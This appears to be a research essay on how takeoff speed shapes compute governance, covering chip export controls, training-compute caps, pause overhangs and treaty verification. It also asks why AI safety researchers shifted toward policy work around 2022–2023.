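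Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that two returns have to be above one. AI must learn to do a growing share of research tasks, or the people doing the rest will hold everything up. It must also become cheaper to run, or a fixed number of chips can't support a growing number of AI researchers. Tadepalli estimated each return from recent data:

1. The efficiency of AI models on fixed tasks has been growing at a rate of about 0.92 a year, measured as a continuous rate.
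2. Research staff at leading developers have been growing at about 0.86 a year.
3. The return in efficiency is therefore 0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07, barely above one.
4. A similar calculation for the share of tasks AI can do, based on how long a task it can complete, gives 3.45.

Both returns were above one in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are so uncertain. The more reliable finding is that efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle, as it had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. At the central estimate, reducing the efficiency return by about 6% would prevent runaway growth in the model.

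The model includes the compute that runs the AI researchers but leaves out the compute they would need for experiments, which is a serious omission. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute in 2024 for the final training of its models, and the other 90% for experiments and other training. If a new idea has to be tested on a large model before anyone can trust it, a million AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips.

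*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to measure how well extra research labour can replace compute. In its main model, labour replaces compute easily, and research could accelerate on existing chips. An alternative model assumes that experiments must grow along with the largest AI systems. In that model, labour can hardly replace compute, and the acceleration stalls without more chips. The available data were not enough to determine which model is right.

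Ho also considers that the best new methods may save compute mainly in very large runs, in which case developers would need larger runs to get the full benefit. But many earlier models assumed that efficiency improved only threefold a year, while Ho estimates tenfold, which would make an explosion more likely. On balance, Ho found an explosion driven by software alone less likely than before, but did not rule it out. Phil Trammell adds in a July 2026 report, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that even millions of AI researchers may find it hard to divide their work and combine the results.

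Cunningham and colleagues turned the question into something developers could measure. They use Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score, and multiply three quantities:

- the return to research, which they put at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year
- the proportional rise in research productivity from a one-point gain on the index
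- the effect of better methods on the index, which they put at about 6.5.

Research accelerates by itself if a one-point gain raises productivity by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. A rough estimate is that a one-point gain has raised productivity by about 9% since AI programming agents appeared. By this measure, the feedback is not yet strong enough, but it is getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI programming had grown a hundredfold in six months.

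These studies show which controls would matter at different takeoff speeds, but not how fast takeoff will be. Limits on the chip supply are most useful when research needs more and more chips, which is also when takeoff is least likely to be fast. Takeoff will tend to be slower in that case because developers must wait for new data centres, and a government can slow research further by restricting the supply of chips. If research can accelerate on existing chips, export controls affect only who is in a position to start, and a government would then have to control what happens inside data centres that are already running.

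A cap on the size of training runs would also miss much of the activity that matters, because a developer could still run any number of AI researchers and small experiments. To slow automated research, a government would have to limit the total compute a developer uses for it. Tadepalli suggests that policymakers who want to slow AI should target efficiency, but governments can't track better methods at a border as they can chips. The most practical way to slow efficiency gains may be to restrict compute for the experiments that produce them.

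### How long the controls take to put in place

Restrictions built into chips take the longest to put in place. Engineers first have to develop them, governments have to require them, and manufacturers have to include them in new chips. Those chips then have to replace or outnumber the old ones. If takeoff comes before 2030, much of this could happen too late.

The last step may be quicker than it sounds, because the industry is growing so fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Suppose that this continues, that owners keep their old chips, and that from some date every new chip has the restriction. After *T* years, the share of the world's AI computing power with the restriction would be

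1 − 2.5⁻ᵀ.

It would reach half after nine months and 90% after two and a half years. Most of the delay therefore comes from the engineering and politics that precede the sale of the restricted chips.

The remaining old chips would still be a problem, since a small fraction of them would be enough for a very large training run. A government that relied on the new chips would need a record of the old ones, because otherwise an owner could use those for forbidden work.

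Officials can start monitoring large training runs without waiting for new hardware, by using sales records, reports from cloud companies and visits to data centres. They also get some warning of new capacity, since a data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build. This warning is useful if takeoff needs new data centres, but if it starts in existing ones, inspectors would need to be there beforehand.

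### Could holding back compute make a later jump larger?

A pause in training can store up progress, known as an overhang. If a government froze the size of training runs for two years but let companies keep buying chips, the first run after the freeze could be about 25 times larger than the last, because the compute used to train leading language models has been growing fivefold a year. If methods also improved tenfold a year during the freeze, that run would be equivalent to one 2,500 times larger than the last using the old methods. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a more conservative figure of tenfold a year for hardware, spending and methods combined, which would still give a hundredfold jump.

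A badly planned pause could turn a slow takeoff into a faster one, because the progress that built up during the pause could arrive all at once when it ended. Without the pause, developers would have made the same progress in steps, and people could have observed each new model before the next one arrived. Carlsmith counts this among the ways restraint could do harm, because society would not have adapted to the built-up progress.

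The calculation is close to a worst case. It assumes that researchers would find better methods just as quickly without large training runs, which Gundlach and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt. A government could also limit both the production and use of chips, so that fewer would pile up, though people could still store up better methods.

How a pause ends also matters. Carlsmith would rather have rules that require evidence of safety at each new level of ability than a single pause followed by an unrestricted race. A regulator could release the stored-up compute gradually by raising the cap in small steps. But this would work only while the agreement held, and a major country that withdrew could use its whole stock of chips at once.

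### What people who expect a fast takeoff propose

Some people who still fear a fast takeoff now strongly support limits on compute. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought a midsize computer cluster might be enough for an AI to outthink people. In 2023 he called on governments to track every AI chip sold and to cap the computing power used in any training run, lowering the cap as methods improved. Someone can expect a fast takeoff and still believe that, for now, only large data centres could start one.

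The falling cap shows how long such a policy could last. Suppose governments set the cap at 10²⁵ FLOP and lower it just fast enough to offset the gains from better methods.

- If the compute needed halves every eight months, the cap must fall to about 5.5 × 10²² FLOP after five years. Sixteen H100s could do a run of that size in 100 days.
- If it falls tenfold a year, the cap must come down to 10²⁰ FLOP. A single H100 could do that in about three days.

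By then inspectors would have to watch for forbidden runs in ordinary offices. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also concludes that the amount of monitored compute must grow over time or be large from the start. It adds that automated research could speed this up.

In 2025 Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty meant only to halt further AI progress, which the United States and China would both join willingly. Carlsmith's essay points to two difficulties that would remain even if governments agreed to such a treaty.

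One problem is secret research. A country can be fairly confident that another isn't building new data centres, but it would find it much harder to rule out a hidden team working on better methods with existing chips. Carlsmith compares this with the ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union secretly broke for years because nobody could check. Looking for such research everywhere would take a level of surveillance that Carlsmith finds frightening in itself. Countries that suspect each other have a reason to continue their own research in secret, and the treaty will hold for less time as a result.

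The other difficulty is deciding when to let development resume. An American company could show its safety evidence to an American regulator without telling its competitors how its model works. But an international body would include people from rival countries, so each government would fear that its secrets would leak. Leaked methods would also help any illegal project and so shorten the pause. A treaty that simply forbids progress avoids this problem at first, but it provides no way to approve a system that turns out to be safe.

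Carlsmith concludes that a large group of countries could probably use control over compute to prevent the most dangerous development for at least a few years, and perhaps somewhat longer, but that a pause of several decades would be very hard to sustain. That is reasonable if catching up takes two to four years. It looks optimistic if MIRI's estimate of 20-fold progress a year holds during a pause and a rival keeps 10% of the leader's compute, because the rival would then catch up in only nine months. The time available depends heavily on keeping hidden stocks of chips small, since a rival with 1% would take twice as long to catch up as one with 10%.

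Even a short delay could be worthwhile. Carlsmith compares the danger from AI with the risks people would face while waiting for its benefits. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of some other catastrophe that ends humanity's prospects. If safe superintelligence would remove these risks, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by enough to offset them. The reduction needed ranges from 0.1 percentage points for someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival to 1 percentage point for someone who cares mainly about people alive today. Carlsmith thinks the first few years of extra safety research could easily achieve that.

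The table compares the main measures in a slow takeoff and in two kinds of fast takeoff. All entries for slow takeoff assume that advanced AI still needs large data centres.

| Measure | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff in large data centres | Fast takeoff on modest hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules and safety tests | Governments can tighten them as evidence arrives | Useful only if already in force | Miss most projects |
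| Export controls on chips and equipment | Can slow a rival for as long as it depends on foreign supply | Affect who has enough chips at the start, but act too slowly afterwards | Little effect |
| Chip records and data-centre inspections | Can grow as the technology changes | Valuable if inspectors already have access | Too many places to watch |
| International cap on training compute | Can follow early warnings, but must fall as methods improve | Must begin before takeoff, and must also cover research compute | Almost impossible to enforce |
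| Restrictions built into chips | Have time to spread | Useful only if most chips already have them | Little effect, since ordinary chips would do |
| Emergency power to shut down data centres | Available as a last resort | Could still work during takeoff if officials notice in time | No clear target |

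## How much of the rise in the value of policy work came from levers rather than time?

Every measure compared above needs enough time to carry it out, a tool that works, and a government that wants to use it. If one of these is missing, the other two are worth very little. We can express this by multiplying three chances:

value of policy work ∝ chance of enough time × chance of a usable tool × chance of political will.

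Suppose that political will stays the same while the other two chances improve. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Chance of enough time | Chance of a usable tool | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Only time improves | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Only tools improve | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Both improve | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 |

More time alone adds 0.04 to the value of policy work and better levers alone add 0.06, but together they add 0.22. More than half of that gain, 0.12, appears only if both improve, so how much credit each one gets depends on which we count first. Time adds 0.04 if counted first and 0.16 if counted second, while levers add 0.06 if counted first and 0.18 if counted second. Averaging over the two orders credits time with 0.10 and levers with 0.12, or 45% and 55% of the gain.

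These shares change if political will improved too. Suppose it rose from 0.1 to 0.4, the same rise as for tools. Averaging over all six orders in which the three factors could change then attributes 30% of the gain to time, 35% to tools and 35% to will. The tools' share falls by more than a third, even though the tools are just as good as before. Comparing only time and tools therefore gives both too much credit if political will also improved.

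The formula also wrongly treats the three chances as independent. The need for huge training runs made both gradual progress and control over chips more likely, and the chances can also affect one another.

### Which came first?

If one of the three changes caused the policy turn, it should have happened shortly before people moved.

| Date | Event | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Christiano argues for a gradual takeoff | Views on time |
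| 2018 | OpenAI measures the growth of training compute | Knowledge of tools |
| Early 2019 | CSET opens with $55 million from Open Philanthropy | Money and staff |
| February 2020 | Flynn recommends controls on chipmaking equipment | Knowledge of tools |
| Mid-2020 | OpenAI introduces GPT-3 | Views on time, knowledge of tools |
| 2021 | Several CSET researchers work in the White House | Staff |
| 7 October 2022 | The United States restricts chip exports to China | Use of a tool |
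| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Political will |
| March to May 2023 | Researchers publish the open letter and the statement on extinction | Political will |
| During 2023 | MIRI makes policy its top priority | Staff |
| October to November 2023 | Biden signs his order and the UK holds its summit | Government action |

The argument for a gradual takeoff was several years old by the time most people moved into policy work. If it had been enough by itself, many people should have turned to policy soon after 2018, or after GPT-3 made the argument more concrete in 2020. But the idea may have spread slowly. It is hard to say how slowly, because the evidence about people's views on takeoff comes mostly from essays, each giving one person's view on one date.

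Knowledge of usable levers fits an earlier and much smaller move into policy work. The group from CSET studied chips, entered government and restricted chips before ChatGPT was released. But Open Philanthropy had funded CSET about a year before Flynn's brief identified chipmaking equipment as the best target, and that funding helped to find the lever.

The largest burst of activity followed ChatGPT. The open letter appeared within four months, and the executive order within eleven. This timing favours public attention as the trigger, but it doesn't rule out levers. The chip controls had come less than eight weeks before ChatGPT, so anyone who moved into policy in 2023 had seen both.

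Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* fell between them. It went out in October and November 2022 to 229 people whom the think tank considered knowledgeable about AI governance from a longtermist point of view, and 107 (47%) replied. They rated how they would feel about funding for each of 53 "intermediate goals", which are more specific than reducing the risk from AI but less specific than a particular project. They also described their overall plan for getting through the development of advanced AI, and estimated the risk of catastrophe and when transformative AI would arrive.

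The public announcement leaves out the ratings, so it can't show whether respondents preferred control over compute to other goals. Rethink Priorities kept the ratings in a shared folder with rules about passing them on, open at first to people who asked and later to anyone with the link. The announcement does show that before ChatGPT, more than two hundred people already knew the subject well, so public attention can't have created the field.

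The survey also shows that the field lacked an agreed plan. Rethink Priorities introduced it by calling "limited strategic clarity" a key bottleneck, which Open Philanthropy had commissioned the survey to help address. The US government had just shown what control over chips could do, yet the specialists were still comparing 53 goals. A Rethink Priorities researcher who co-wrote the survey later regretted its timing, commenting after the results came out that ChatGPT and other events had "majorly changed the landscape" and opened "various policy windows". The comment doesn't mention chips or takeoff.

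### What reasons did people give at the time?

Some people did name time or levers, including Barnett and McGuire in the earlier accounts. But Barnett was predicting what governments would do and McGuire was explaining a policy towards China, so neither was describing why people in AI safety changed careers.

Grace's essay of December 2022 is closer to the question, because it collects the reasons people in the field had given for not trying to slow AI down. Grace lists ten objections, three of them from the blogger Scott Alexander. Half of them are about how other people would behave:

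- Less careful countries would win an arms race.
- The whole world would have to coordinate.
- AI researchers who were friendly to the safety community would feel betrayed.
- Hardly anyone could be convinced that the risk was real.
- Regulators wouldn't understand advanced AI well enough to write good rules.

Most of the other objections are about whether a delay would be worth having. Some people thought it would put off disaster by only a few years, and others thought advanced AI would protect humanity from other dangers. None of the ten objections is that takeoff would be too fast for governments to react, or that governments had nothing they could control. In one objection, gradual progress is even a reason against slowing down, because faster research now might make later progress smoother, and that smoothness might matter more than the extra years.

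Grace also quotes two people who expected a fast takeoff. Byrnes thought regulation would fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like scientific research and the jobs it creates. Yudkowsky predicted in August 2022 that "the public will be toothless vs AGI lab heads". Both argued that a government would lack the will or the strength to stand up to the developers, whereas the older view implied that it would have no time or no target.

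Grace's list of ways to slow AI puts control over compute eighth, after measures such as persuading researchers, publicising the danger and moving money to safer projects. Grace gives it one line and doesn't mention in that line the chip controls introduced only eleven weeks earlier. If the discovery of those controls had been what made slowing AI seem possible, the list would probably give them more prominence.

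The essay is evidence only about deliberate efforts to slow AI, which were more controversial than other policy work. Grace warns that it reflects a "one-person window" on a large community. Conversations in Washington may have been quite different. But Grace had been discussing the subject with people for "many months" and thought they were becoming more receptive, so some of the shift had begun before ChatGPT.

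### Was policy work undervalued all along?

Grace's own explanation is that people gave up on political problems much sooner than on technical ones. If someone had given up on alignment that quickly in 2005, Grace argues, the field would never have started.

Societies often hold back valuable technologies, although people also assumed that no one could. According to Grace, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have barely pursued human cloning, despite having signed no agreement to hold back. These comparisons are imperfect, since cloning offers a government much less wealth and military power than AI does. But they show that public disapproval and ordinary safety rules have often been enough to restrain a technology without a world treaty or a physical chokepoint.

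Grace's "weak guess" was that people in the field were this pessimistic because they tended to mistakenly treat any force above zero as overwhelming. They would then count a delay that couldn't last forever as no delay, and a rule that missed one dangerous project as worthless. In the formula above, this amounts to rounding a small chance down to zero, which makes the whole product zero, so policy work seems to have no value however much time there is.

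If Grace is right, policy work was already worth more than people thought, and part of the apparent rise in its value came from people correcting that error, not from extra time or levers. The size of that part is difficult to estimate because nobody tried hard to pass AI safety laws in 2015, so there is no record of how such an attempt would have gone.

### Why people who expected a fast takeoff also turned to policy

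MIRI is the best test of whether extra time explains the turn to policy, because its leaders had not come to expect a slow takeoff. The summary at the start of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* attributes MIRI's shift to pessimism about alignment research and the political opening after ChatGPT. It mentions neither a slow takeoff nor control over chips.

The first of these reasons can make people turn to policy even if policy work is no more promising than before. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that policy has a 2% chance of preventing a disaster and alignment research has a 5% chance. If research's chance falls to 1%, a sensible organisation will switch to policy, although policy's chance is still 2%. One reader of MIRI's announcement argued similarly that if nobody could speed up alignment work, the only choice left was to slow down AI. A count of people who moved into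 policy would therefore overstate how much the value of policy work had risen.

Even after ChatGPT, MIRI expected that public opinion would have to shift further before governments did enough. Another reader was more pessimistic and predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence while discouraging people from technical research.

MIRI's aim in policy work was to gain time. It wanted governments to halt frontier development "for a very long time", long enough for the world to find another way forward. An organisation with this aim doesn't need a slow takeoff as long as governments act before takeoff begins. The formula above doesn't account for this because it treats the amount of time as fixed, while an effective pause would increase it.

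Levers matter much more in MIRI's later proposals. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the companion site to a book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, sets out a plan that relies largely on controlling chips. Governments would shut down production of advanced AI chips and check that the remaining chip factories made only other kinds. They would track existing AI chips and let owners use them only to run today's models or weaker ones. Inspectors might have to take measurements inside data centres, though new chip designs could allow some remote checks.

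MIRI's governance researchers have since asked how long such a plan would remain possible. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines developments, including the spread of hardware and algorithmic progress, that could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. MIRI turned to policy mainly because the political climate had become more receptive and research looked hopeless, but the value of the policies it now proposes depends heavily on compute.

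### Which policy work needs control over compute?

Much policy work would still be possible even if chips were as easy to copy as software. Governments could require developers to test their models, report accidents and pay for the harm they cause.

| Policy | What it needs most | Role of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Access to the model and skilled testers | A threshold can help choose which models to test |
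| Incident reporting | A legal duty and an office that acts on reports | A threshold can help choose who reports |
| Liability for harm | Courts, and a developer able to pay | None |
| Approval before further development | A regulator that can refuse | Records of compute help to catch violations |
| Limits on a developer's research | Detailed knowledge of what it runs | Essential if the limit is on compute |
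| Export controls on chips | Control of the supply chain | Essential |
| International limits on training | Checks inside other countries | Essential with current methods |

The measures near the top of the table were also the least controversial among specialists. In 2023, 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society answered a survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) about 50 safety practices for developers of advanced AI. GovAI's *New Survey* reports that on average 85% agreed with each practice and fewer than 5% disagreed. The list included tests for dangerous abilities, outside audits, and red-teaming, none of which requires a government to control chips. The most disputed practice was avoiding sudden jumps in capability, with which only 16% disagreed. However, the experts were judging what companies should do, which is easier to support than a law requiring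 it.

Such measures get much of their value from extra time. A tester has to find a problem, officials have to understand it, and a legislature has to change the rules before a much more dangerous model appears. Liability is slower still, because a court can award damages only after someone has been harmed, and it can't remedy extinction. The larger the share of policy work these measures make up, the stronger the case that extra time explains the rise in its value.

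These measures also need tools, though not necessarily compute. Only once models like GPT-4 existed could testers usefully check them for dangerous abilities, and language models also gave lawmakers something definite to regulate. Part of the gain from better tools therefore came from testing methods, and crediting all of it to chips would exaggerate the importance of compute governance.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith similarly distinguishes domestic from international policy. Within one country, a regulator could demand evidence of safety before a company moves to the next stage of development, much as regulators do with aircraft and nuclear power. Carlsmith thinks a government that made a serious effort could even restrict domestic AI research with reasonable success, since governments already forbid some research on dangerous viruses and weapons.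 Rival countries have no common authority over them, so each would have to rely on checking the other's chips.

Some domestic measures depend on control over compute. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a proposal from 2026, argues that taxes on AI output, bans on new data centres and six-month pauses in training would each have serious drawbacks. It recommends limiting the compute that companies use for their own research, starting with a hard cap on the total. A regulator would need to know how each company was using its chips, which is much more than testing or incident reporting requires. Control over compute therefore adds more to policies that would stop or slow development than to those that try to make it safer as it continues.

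### How much did the political opening matter?

Carlsmith calls widespread political will "the first and most central bottleneck" to serious restraint of AI. The compute supply chain comes second in this account, giving leverage to governments that have already decided to act. As evidence that political will could appear, Carlsmith cites the Second World War, when the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people once they understood the threat.

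The chip controls fit this order if we separate the will to compete with China from the will to restrain American developers. The government already wanted to compete with China in 2022, so it used a lever once officials found one. The will to restrain American developers was much weaker until after ChatGPT and the public statements by leading scientists. Researchers had been measuring the size of training runs since at least 2018, but the government based a threshold on that measure only once it wanted to regulate the models.

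The open letter of March 2023 supports the same conclusion. It listed oversight of large pools of computing power alongside a new regulator, audits, watermarks on AI-generated content and liability. With so many requests, its writers were trying to get governments to act at all and were not relying on any one lever.

But gradual progress may deserve part of the credit for the political opening. ChatGPT could attract attention because companies release weaker systems on the way to stronger ones. Carlsmith expects the will to act to grow as AI touches more people's lives and evidence of its dangers accumulates. A longer takeoff therefore gives governments more time to act and voters a reason to demand action.

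This argument has a limit, because visible progress before takeoff drew the public's attention. AI can make such progress and still take off quickly, without the years of warning during takeoff that the extra-time explanation requires.

### When belief in extra time leads people to look for levers

People look harder for tools when they expect to be able to use them. A researcher who thinks takeoff will last a week has little reason to spend three years on inspection methods, unless governments can adopt them beforehand. If a belief in extra time led people to study chips, some of the credit for what they found belongs to time. In the first invented example, if nobody would have looked for better tools without the improvement in time, the whole gain of 0.22 is due to time. If people would have found the tools anyway, between 0.04 and 0.16 is due to time, depending on which change is counted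 first.

The history gives some support to both cases. CSET was funded before it had made a recommendation about chips. But Gwern and Berglas had thought about restricting hardware by 2012, when few people in the field expected governments to have much time. Fear of advanced AI was enough to make them consider this. Others studied chips because they cared about military competition, and would probably have done so whatever anyone believed about takeoff.

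The influence can also run the other way, because seeing a government use a tool makes it easier to believe that governments will act again. The October 2022 rule showed that officials could impose large costs on powerful companies over AI, which may have raised expectations of political will among people who had seen no hope of it. This is plausible, but neither MIRI's summary nor the comment on Rethink Priorities' survey gives it as a reason.

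### Can a lever for rivalry make cooperation harder?

The chip controls may have made some policy work less valuable, because they gave the United States a tool against China when many people in AI safety hoped the two countries would agree to slow down together. Carlsmith illustrates the stakes with a hypothetical in which the chance of extinction is 50% if your country rushes to build superintelligence and gets there first, 60% if its rival gets there first, and 10% if both go slowly.

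We can compare the choices by scoring extinction as 0, a world led by your country as 1 and a world led by its rival as *v*, where *v* is at most 1. We also assume that if both countries go slowly and survive, the result is worth the average of the last two scores, (1 + *v*)/2.

- If the rival rushes, getting there first is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and letting the rival win is worth 0.4*v*. Rushing is always better.
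- If the rival goes slowly, rushing is still worth 0.5, but going slowly is worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2, or 0.45 + 0.45*v*. Going slowly is better if *v* is more than about 0.11.

A country should do whatever it expects its rival to do, unless it thinks a world led by the rival would be worth less than about a ninth of one led by itself. Carlsmith compares this to a stag hunt, a game in which both players do best by cooperating but each will cooperate only if the other seems likely to. Expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling. If a country announces that it wants the largest possible lead, its rival has reason to expect it to rush, and so to rush too.

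Sullivan announced almost exactly that aim in September 2022, and the chip controls followed three weeks later. In the formula, the controls raised the chance of a usable tool but may have lowered the chance that China would want an agreement. If the chance of a tool rises fourfold, as in the invented example, the chance that China would want an agreement would have to fall by more than three quarters to make cooperative policy less valuable overall. A smaller fall would still cancel part of the gain.

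It is hard to tell whether the damage was that large. China and the United States were rivals long before the controls and had other reasons to distrust each other. An agreement to limit training would also need much of the same knowledge about chips that the controls required, so the controls may have helped to prepare for one. Carlsmith adds that some governments may not believe in the danger, in which case they will rush regardless of what the other side does.

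Expectations of cooperation are now low. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asked 350 foreign policy experts how they expected AI to be governed by 2035. The experts saw an agreement between the United States and China as the most likely route to binding rules, but CFR calls it a dim prospect because relations are so poor. More than 80% expected governance to be fragmented, and only 5% thought domestic institutions would keep pace with AI. These answers suggest that foreign policy experts now see political will and time as scarcer than tools.

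### How precise an answer is possible?

Levers best explain why a small group in Washington worked on chips before 2022, since its members named the chokepoint as their reason and built a policy around it. Public attention best explains why the larger turn came in 2023, though some people had begun to change their minds earlier. Extra time has the weakest support in the reasons people gave, but they may have left it out because by 2022 most of them took gradual progress for granted. It matters most to the value of testing, reporting and ordinary regulation.

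This evidence doesn't show what percentage of the rise came from levers, and the 45% and 55% in the example come from invented inputs. To estimate the split, we would need to know what the same people thought about time, tools and will before and after they moved into policy work. Essays written afterwards are less reliable because people tend to remember the reasons that turned out well. The researcher who regretted the timing of Rethink Priorities' survey suggested running it again in a year or two. A second round with the same 229 people could have asked how their estimates of all three had changed since October 2022.
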